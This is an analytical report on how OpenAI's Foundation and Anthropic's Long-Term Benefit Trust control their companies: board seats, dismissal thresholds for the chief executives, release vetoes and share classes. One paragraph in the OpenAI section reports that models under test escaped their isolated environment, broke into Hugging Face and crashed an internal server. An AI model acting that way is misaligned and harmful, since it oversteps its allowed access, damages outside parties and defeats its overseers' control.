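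Investors would find it hard to remove a director. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it to reach two-thirds. Neither Microsoft nor the remaining shareholders could do that without the other. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Its 26% will shrink if OpenAI Group sells more shares, which would make removal by investors easier. Its right to appoint directors would not shrink, because that right comes from its Class N stock rather than its ordinary shares.

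The Foundation keeps its rights for as long as it holds the Class N stock. Neither attorney general's document sets a sunset, such as a date or a minimum shareholding, and the California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the stock. Those directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, so they would need to justify giving it up on those grounds. The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control at OpenAI Group, or to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors. The notice requirement doesn't mention surrendering the stock outright, but that would presumably count as a change of control.

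The memorandum requires notice to the attorney general but not the attorney general's consent. The notice period gives the office time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and to go to court. It begins only when the notice contains all the material facts.

OpenAI Group's directors cannot weaken the Foundation's position by themselves. They need its written approval to issue more Class N stock, change the mission, sell the company, amend the corporate governance guidelines, or alter the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm. They also need it to create most kinds of stock with a vote on directors. The memorandum makes an exception for some issues of Class B common stock and leaves the details to other documents. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that OpenAI had not amended OpenAI Group's charter since the restructuring.

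### The two-thirds rule

Since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a report on an e-commerce news site. The rule is in OpenAI Group's bylaws, and the attorneys general's conditions do not cover the chief executive's dismissal. The public learned of the rule from Musk's lawsuit. An analysis of the bylaws by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, came out on 10 May 2026.

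The two-thirds figure comes from a second-hand account of what an expert hired by one side wrote. It is probably right, since a voting threshold leaves little room for opinion. The exact wording of the bylaw could still affect how the votes are counted, especially when directors are absent.

The rule makes Altman harder to dismiss at some board sizes but not others. The table assumes that Altman is the only employee on the board, as he was in September 2026, and that every director votes.

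| Directors, including Altman | Votes needed: simple majority of all | Votes needed: two thirds of nonemployees |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 |

Before July 2026, OpenAI Group had seven directors: Altman, Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. Dismissing Altman would have taken four votes under either the two-thirds rule or a simple majority. That July, the OpenAI Foundation announced two new members of its own board and OpenAI Group's: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. If nobody has left since, OpenAI Group has nine directors, eight of them nonemployees, and dismissing Altman takes six votes instead of the five a simple majority would require. Three outside directors can therefore keep him in office,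 whereas under a simple majority he would need four of them plus his own vote.

The old rule, however, was based on votes of the nonprofit's board, which has a different membership. When it consisted of the seven directors above and Zico Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's board, a simple majority was five of eight. The new rule required four of six, one vote fewer. The Foundation's board has since grown to eleven, so the old rule would now require six votes, the same number as the new one. But under the old rule those votes could come from any of the ten directors other than Altman, rather than from only eight.

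Absences can make a two-thirds vote harder to reach if the bylaw counts directors who don't attend. Delaware's default counts only those who attend, but some companies count everyone in office. Mint's *Do Nvidia bylaws allow its board to remove Jensen Huang* reports that the chipmaker's bylaws require six of its eleven directors to remove the chief executive, so a director who stays away helps him. If OpenAI's bylaw works the same way and two of the eight outside directors miss the meeting, all six who attend must vote for dismissal, whereas a bylaw that counted only those present would require four. If three are missing, the meeting cannot dismiss Altman at all. On the old seven-member board, with two outside directors away, a simple majority would have been three of the five people present, but two thirds of all six nonemployees would still have been four.

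Excluding employees from the count helps the outside directors when several executives sit on the board. Under the present rule, any two of the three outside directors on the 2023 board could have dismissed Altman without Ilya Sutskever's vote.

Reappointing Altman might take fewer votes than dismissing him. The reported rule covers dismissal, and if appointing a chief executive takes an ordinary majority, five of the nine directors could reappoint him. Altman could be one of the five, because he would keep his board seat after losing the job. If six outside directors dismissed him and two objected, he could return once two of the six changed their minds. The Foundation could make this harder by removing Altman from OpenAI Group's board at the same time, in which case three of the six would have to change their minds.

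### Going through the Foundation

The two-thirds rule applies to OpenAI Group's directors, but the Foundation chooses those directors. OpenAI says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", and the attorneys general's documents don't require more than an ordinary vote of the Foundation's board to do so. Unless the Foundation's bylaws require more votes, six of its eleven directors could replace Altman's supporters on OpenAI Group's board, and the new board could then dismiss him by a two-thirds vote.

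Replacing OpenAI Group's directors is not a simple way around the two-thirds rule, because the two boards overlap. Apart from Altman, the Foundation has ten directors, and all but Kolter and Paul Christiano are the same eight people who vote on his dismissal at OpenAI Group. If most of those eight want to keep him, they are unlikely to vote at the Foundation to replace themselves.

Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Both attorneys general required that the chair stay off OpenAI Group's board. Kolter may attend all the board's meetings and receives everything its directors receive, but has no vote. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment as a Foundation director, a member of the committee and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. Christiano led alignment research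 at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

Kolter and Christiano cannot vote to dismiss Altman, but their votes on the Foundation's board could make his dismissal possible. Suppose five of the eight outside directors at OpenAI Group want him gone, one short of the required two thirds. The same five also need one more vote on the Foundation's board, which Kolter or Christiano could supply. Those six could then remove one director who opposes the dismissal from OpenAI Group's board. That would leave seven outside directors, and five votes would meet the two-thirds requirement.

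With four in favour, both Kolter and Christiano would have to join them, and the Foundation would have to remove two opponents. Replacing the two would be better, since Altman and his remaining supporters could otherwise stay away and deny the meeting a quorum. With only three in favour, the workaround fails, because adding Kolter and Christiano makes five of eleven, short of a majority. The Foundation can therefore get around the two-thirds rule only when the outside directors are close to evenly split or just short of the threshold.

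Altman would probably learn of an attempt to remove him in advance, because he sits on the Foundation's board and would normally receive notice of its meetings. The directors depended on secrecy in 2023, and a plan that needs votes on two boards would be harder to keep secret. The directors might also try to repeal the two-thirds bylaw before they vote on Altman. Five of nine directors could do this if OpenAI Group's charter lets its board amend the bylaws by simple majority and nothing in the bylaws protects the two-thirds rule. However, lawyers who write a supermajority rule usually protect it from repeal by simple majority.

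Directors of the two boards also owe different duties. Foundation directors must serve the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI Group directors must balance that mission against the interests of stockholders and others, except on safety and security issues, where the charter says they must consider only the mission. Someone who sits on both boards could therefore reasonably support replacing a chief executive as a Foundation director but hesitate as a Group director. It is unclear whether dismissing a chief executive over safety counts as a safety and security issue. If it does, Group directors could not lawfully weigh a fall in the share price. The California memorandum requires annual training for people who sit on both boards. OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers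 deliver it.

Christiano's appointment also gives the Foundation two directors, him and Kolter, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Delaware required at least two within a year. California's narrower wording calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, so on a strict reading, someone who was on the board then should have given up a seat at OpenAI Group by late October 2026. OpenAI had also described the change as a Foundation director moving across. But "current" might mean current at the deadline, and the purpose of the condition seems met either way.

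The strict reading would change the vote count. If one of the outside directors who served in 2025 left OpenAI Group's board, the board would have eight members, and five votes would dismiss Altman under either rule. The Foundation would then have a third director with no vote at the company.

### The power to halt a release

The Foundation can also overrule Altman on a particular model without dismissing him. OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among its first four members. Morris (2024) reported that he was no longer a member by mid-September. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 set out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published the resolution.

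Normally, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Under the California memorandum, the committee can then require safeguards "up to and including halting the release", even for a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. If Altman released a model that the committee had halted, OpenAI Group would presumably be in breach of that contract, and the Foundation could sue or replace directors.

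Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. The testimony shows that the committee is more than a formality, but not what would happen if it refused a release that Altman badly wanted, since a company gives up much less by accepting a delay than by accepting a refusal. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why.

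On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more serious problem, which arose in testing rather than from a release. Models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

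The power to halt a release would not alone have prevented any of this. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, and its right of approval may well cover decisions about testing, but the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

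Within weeks the committee faced a decision about releasing OpenAI's next model, Astra, which the company had judged to have critical capabilities in cyber operations, the highest risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI released Astra around the start of September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, says the committee has the final say on such releases. It must therefore have approved Astra or decided not to stop it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Christiano joined.

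The committee consists of part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If most of the Foundation's directors agree with him, they may never ask for the staff.

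The committee's authority is also better protected than its members' positions. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's powers, but the memorandum guaranteed Kolter the chair only at the time of the restructuring. A majority of the Foundation's board could presumably appoint a more accommodating chair without changing the committee's powers.

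### Is the control real?

The day after the deal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly counters this, though two delays are weak evidence of control over a whole company. The nonprofit's board also tried once, in 2023, to impose its judgement.

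Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a large improvement on the December 2024 plan, which had no safety veto and no power over directors, but doubts that people who sit on both boards can keep their two roles apart. If they end up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to appoint and remove directors will mostly strengthen those same people against large investors such as Microsoft. This worry is more plausible because the idea of giving the nonprofit special votes surfaced as a defence against Musk. Class N stock works as an anti-takeover provision whatever the Foundation's directors do with it, and it protects Altman from outsiders as long as those directors support him.

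Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, also thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The two newest directors at OpenAI Group add to the concern about independence, because both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. California requires a majority of the directors to be independent, but OpenAI Group's board decides whether a business relationship compromises a director's judgement.

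OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, since a Foundation board of outsiders would know less about the company, and knowing too little hurt the outside directors in 2023. Kolter's and Christiano's observer seats may solve that problem better, because they provide the information without the second set of duties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Taylor praised the new structure in a statement and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in discussion with the two states. Jennings said the commitments require "primacy for safety and security".

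Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who thinks such guardians can damage both investors and the mission, told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He does not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, partly because he believes Altman selected the current board. This overstates Altman's role in choosing it. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and OpenAI's published list still had him on both boards. Altman also did not get the board he wanted that November. Christiano is not an obvious ally of Altman either. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

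Still, few observers expect this board to dismiss Altman. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thought the directors were pressing for better returns to investors. Olson wrote in April, when the two rules still required the same four votes at OpenAI Group. The directors' support protected Altman then, and the two-thirds rule added no protection unless some directors missed the meeting.

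### Musk's lawsuit and a possible listing

A court might have removed Altman without any vote by the directors. *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (Perlman, 2026) reports that in April 2026, weeks before the trial, Musk said he would ask for Altman's removal as chief executive, and OpenAI objected that the late change raised many new issues. The verdict for OpenAI in May left both Altman and the new structure in place. The jurors did not rule on whether the Foundation's control is adequate or whether the two-thirds rule is wise. Schizer's criticism of OpenAI's governance did not settle those questions either because, as Piedmont Exedra explained, he based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume.

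California's attorney general can still enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the Foundation's directors kept people on OpenAI Group's board who were undermining the mission. But they would be enforcing the directors' duties, and could not dismiss the chief executive themselves.

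OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive. A listing would not automatically end either one. OpenAI Group would probably count as a controlled company, because the Foundation alone chooses its directors, and stock exchanges excuse such companies from some rules on independent directors. The California memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

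Investors may want the terms changed before they buy shares. Fried said that if OpenAI's structure lowered the share price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. The Foundation's directors would then have to decide whether the new terms were good for the Foundation. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and a higher share price would give it more money to spend on its mission. Directors who wanted to give up some control could therefore argue that the charity would benefit, but most of them would also be on the board of OpenAI Group, the company selling the shares. To list in the United States, OpenAI Group would have to file its charter and bylaws publicly, so investors could read the two-thirds rule before buying.

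## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects four of the company's seven directors. The trustees own no Anthropic stock and do not sit on its board, whereas most of the people who choose OpenAI's directors are OpenAI directors themselves. The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but they can replace directors who decline to do so. In early October 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, which left its appointees one vote short of being able to dismiss Amodei on their own.

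### A stockholder with no financial stake

The documents for Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic redesigned the committee with outside lawyers. It announced the resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

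Anthropic reasoned that directors put stockholders first because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. But AI could do great harm, or great good, to people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could take those people into account, but nobody could require it to. The Trust was meant to be a stockholder that would hold directors accountable for the company's public purpose as well as its profits. Anthropic expected it to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and concentrate on extreme events. The trustees might, for example, make sure that executives had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

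*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), describes the trust as a Delaware "purpose trust". Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but a purpose trust exists to pursue an aim. This one has the same aim as Anthropic, so the trustees have to weigh stockholders' returns along with the mission and the interests of people the company affects. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, serve only a mission.

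The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023 and only the Trust holds. The stock carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. It pays no dividends and would pay nothing if Anthropic were wound up, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026).

The number of directors the Trust could elect grew in stages, each beginning on a fixed date or earlier if Anthropic raised enough money. Fried and Reiter describe these triggers. The 2024 dates come from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter on the blog AI Lab Watch.

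| Trust's seats | Trigger | When the right took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | None | 2023 |
| 2 of 5 | May 2026, or $5 billion raised | July 2024 |
| 3 of 5 | May 2027, or $6 billion raised | November 2024 |
| 4 of 7 | Anthropic enlarged the board | By April 2026 |

The charter protected this majority. Anthropic could not change the number of seats without the Trust's consent, unless the Trust received at least half of any new ones. The move from five seats to seven met that condition, with one new seat for the Trust and one for the other stockholders.

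The Trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. It was due to elect its first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. The Trust's chair cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society (Advanced Television, 2025, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*). Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*). Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

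The Trust could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024 but took seventeen months to do so. Its appointees kept that majority for less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

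Accounts differ on which directors the Trust chose. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, among the Trust's four appointees in April 2026. They list Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, as a director elected by the common stockholders. According to loops, the Trust chose Liddell and the common stockholders elected Daniela Amodei. Anthropic (2026) did not say who had appointed Liddell when it announced his appointment in February, and loops inferred the answer by elimination. The difference matters because the trustees can remove only the directors they elect. If Daniela Amodei held one of their seats, they could replace her before a vote on her brother.

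### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones to one-year terms. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, so Amodei has a say but no vote in choosing people who might later want to replace him. Trustees hold no equity, receive no share of the profits and are paid only for their time.

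The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left within the first year. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who both run charities, finished their terms in January 2026. That month, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. The other newcomers were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

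Cuéllar left the Trust later in 2026 to work for Anthropic, which left three trustees until the Trust chose a successor. A rule against owning stock does not prevent trustees from having an interest in a future job at the company, though Cuéllar's move does not show that such an interest influenced him as a trustee.

The trustees' expertise has also changed. In 2023 Anthropic listed their backgrounds as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. By the time Bernanke joined, the list was global health, national security, law, policy and economics. AI safety was no longer on it, although the trustees are supposed to notice when executives take too much risk with a model. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, but this right is less useful to trustees who don't know what to ask for. Anthropic may also refuse in some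 cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, including five days' notice of some major transactions. These included a transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes and, on loops's reading, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. In October 2026 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. Fried and Reiter found no veto over major transactions in the charter. The two descriptions are compatible if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. In five days the Trust could alert those directors, and perhaps replace one or two, but this would help only if the transaction still needed the board's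 approval.

The trustees also advise the board and the executives. They reportedly advised on the release of Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations because Mythos is good at finding security flaws in software. If so, they took part in one of the company's most important safety decisions, but Anthropic was free to ignore their advice. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, can order the company to halt a release.

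### A vote on the chief executive

Soon after the OpenAI crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The spokesperson added that this would remain true even after the Trust had appointed three of the five directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* draws the same conclusion from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026.

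The statement is correct but incomplete. Fried and Reiter read the charter as letting the Trust remove its own appointees at any time, with or without cause. The trustees could therefore replace directors who supported Amodei with people willing to dismiss him, though the new directors could still decline to do so. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought in 2023 that something like Altman's dismissal could happen there.

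Three unpublished contracts might have limited the trustees' freedom. The trust agreement could restrict when they may remove a director. A voting agreement, to which the Trust seems to be a party, could bind it to appoint certain people. An investors' rights agreement could require more than a simple majority of the board for some decisions.

According to loops, the board had six members in early October 2026. The common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors holding voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. The charter let the chief executive break tied votes, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

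Suppose the Trust's three appointees had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three directors had voted against. Amodei would have stayed in office, because three votes out of six are not a majority. His conflict of interest would have barred him from casting the extra, tie-breaking vote, but he and his sister could still have cast their ordinary votes.

The table shows what would have happened if only the Trust's appointees had voted for dismissal. The results assume that Anthropic's bylaws followed Delaware's default rule, which requires the votes of a majority of the directors present.

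| Situation | Directors present | Votes needed | Trust's votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat vacant, Amodei attends | 6 | 4 | 3 | He stays |
| Seat vacant, Amodei stays away | 5 | 3 | 3 | Dismissed |
| Seat filled, everyone attends | 7 | 4 | 4 | Dismissed |

Amodei would have had a strong reason to attend, because his presence would have kept the number of votes needed at four even if he abstained. His opponents could have won over Razavi, or the trustees could have filled the empty seat with someone who shared their view.

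The tie-break mattered more in votes unrelated to Amodei's own job. If the six directors had split evenly over whether to release a model, he would normally have had no conflict of interest and could have decided the matter. He and two allies could therefore outvote the Trust's three appointees on most questions while the seat was vacant. A fourth appointee would have let the Trust's appointees outvote the other three directors whenever they agreed. The Trust gave up that control by leaving the seat empty for more than four months.

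Under an earlier version of the charter, the board might also have needed either the vote of the director elected by the preferred stockholders or the votes of at least 61% of all directors for matters listed in the investors' rights agreement. The Trust's appointees would have fallen short with three of five directors (60%) or four of seven (57%). On the board of seven, they would have needed Razavi or any other fifth director. Since the investors' rights agreement is not public, outsiders could not tell whether dismissing the chief executive was on the list. loops found that the charter no longer contained the 61% rule after Anthropic amended it in September 2026, but thought that the agreement probably still gave Razavi some special powers.

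If the directors had dismissed Amodei, he could not have reversed the decision as a founder with most of the votes could. Only the holder of the Class T stock could remove the Trust's directors without cause. Amodei's supporters could have pressured the board, as Altman's did in 2023, or tried to abolish the Trust.

### Who could have abolished the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. The three lawyers describe several ways to change its terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required vote would rise as the Trust gained power, but gave no figures.

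AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware in 2024. Under the charter, an amendment affecting the Trust needed 75% of the general stockholder vote until November 2025 and 85% after that, not counting the Trust's own stock. The 85% figure in reports from 2026 is therefore the later stage of the same rule.

Instead of the 85% vote, three groups could separately approve the amendment: holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, holders of half of the preferred stock from the first large investment round, and holders of 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Either way, at least 75% of the board also had to support it. On a board of five that meant four directors, so any two of the Trust's three appointees could have stopped it.

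loops read the charter in October 2026 and found nothing in it that let stockholders override the Trust. It did contain a procedure for turning Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but this required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The thresholds found in 2024 were conditions for amending the charter, and meeting them may not have been enough. AI Lab Watch had already noticed that another clause seemed to stop Anthropic from weakening the Trust for as long as the Class T stock existed. It suspected that it had misread the clause, but loops later read it in much the same way. If that reading is right, the override that Anthropic described in 2023 would work through the trust agreement. If stockholders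 can rewrite that agreement, they can presumably replace the trustees, or instruct them to give the consent that the charter requires.

The trust agreement probably used the 85% threshold too. The lawyers who designed the Trust wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and Anthropic all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments, but Anthropic has amended its charter several times since then.

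An 85% threshold would have been hard to reach without the founders. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 estimate that values each of the seven founders' stakes at about $7 billion, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. Together the founders would have owned about 13% of the company. Their share of the votes was larger because some of the stock, including Google's and Amazon's, carried no votes. If more than about a seventh of all the shares had no vote, the founders held more than 15% of the votes and could have blocked an 85% majority by themselves. The alternative route also required the support of three quarters of the founders' stock.

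Outside investors therefore probably could not have abolished the Trust in 2026 without the founders' support, but the two groups together could have. They would be most likely to act together if the trustees tried to dismiss a founder whom investors also wanted to keep.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an override

Critics have long suspected that the Trust is powerless. If stockholders can rewrite its terms whenever they dislike its decisions, the trustees may avoid such decisions, and stockholders would never need to use that power. AI Lab Watch thought most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably lay in the agreement that outsiders could not read. loops wants Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and the voting agreement, since the public has an interest in knowing who governs such capable models.

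AI Lab Watch was especially worried about a clause that lets Anthropic, and groups of long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings, "enforce" the Trust. The clause is probably less worrying than it sounds, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, and Delaware law allows the trust agreement to name someone else to enforce them. It would be dangerous only if the rules were vague enough for stockholders to challenge ordinary decisions.

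Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks Anthropic's design is workable because of the override. He and Idan Reiter studied companies where investors share power with "guardians", people who appoint their own successors and are supposed to protect a mission. Critics usually complain that guardians do too little, because founders, staff and investors all push for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them, and they aren't rewarded for serving the mission well, so they may hurt both investors and the mission.

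Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

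In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and Unilever's chief executive later resigned. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, although the directors had set out to end those sales. Unilever separated from its whole ice cream business in 2025.

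Fried and Reiter count OpenAI in 2023 as a second failure of the same kind, because the attempt to remove Altman endangered investors and ended with him still in charge. Anthropic's stockholders had an override, whereas neither Unilever nor OpenAI's investors could dismiss the guardians. Fried expects the trustees to back down before anyone uses the override, and Fried and Reiter do not think stockholders would use it lightly. They argue that if a model threatened humanity, most stockholders would probably not object to the Trust's directors acting, and those who did might fear public criticism or government intervention.

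Two failures among three companies are thin evidence, and both are open to other readings. A share price that falls over several months may have more than one cause. The claim that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted on safety assumes that safety was the reason for the dismissal, and the people involved disagree about that. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The Ben & Jerry's case gives some support to the Trust's critics, since Unilever prevailed on the Israeli sales without a formal override.

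The critics and Fried largely agree that the trustees will stop short of anything a large majority of stockholders strongly opposes. They disagree about whether it is worse for trustees to intervene needlessly or to fail to intervene when they should. An unnecessary boycott of an ice cream market costs investors money, and a needless halt to a model would do the same on a larger scale. If trustees failed to stop a dangerous model because they feared for their own positions, people who own no shares would bear much of the harm. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity, and that the override makes the Trust less able to protect the public. But they doubt that one or two companies with guardians can protect the public much, because competitors would take up whatever projects those companies abandoned.

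Besides the override, the Trust's delays in electing directors may also help explain its weakness. It took seventeen months to elect a majority and left Kreps's seat empty from May to October, though no stockholder vote forced either delay. Finding a director with the right experience and no conflicts takes time, particularly when so many large companies do business with Anthropic. Still, a missing director weakened the Trust on every divided vote, whereas the override would have weakened it only if founders and investors had agreed to act.

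## Anthropic as a listed company: the founders' share and the seventh director

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the terms of the listing, the company's seven founders together control a majority of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still has four of the seven board seats, but it shares control of one with a board committee that includes a founder. The trustees can therefore no longer form a majority against Dario Amodei just by replacing their appointees.

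These terms come mainly from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company amended the prospectus in November and kept the founders' 50.1% of general votes. A few details come from a September draft that Reuters saw and may have changed since.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. In the table, "general votes" are votes on mergers, stockholder proposals and similar business, and on the three directors the Trust does not elect.

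| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Full | Public investors, founders and other insiders |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None | Founder LLC |
| T (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | None | The Trust |
| E | Certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders |
| N | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google |

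Anthropic's Class N stock is different from OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the OpenAI Foundation its control. Anthropic's Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sell, the number of voting shares will grow, but all Class A shares together will still carry 49.9% of general votes. Each public investor's vote will then count for slightly less, while the founders' share will keep its full weight.

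The founders also own Class A stock, which gives each of them about 1.6% of all general votes after the offering, according to a second Financial Express article. That makes about 11% for the seven founders, so when they all agree they cast roughly 61% of general votes.

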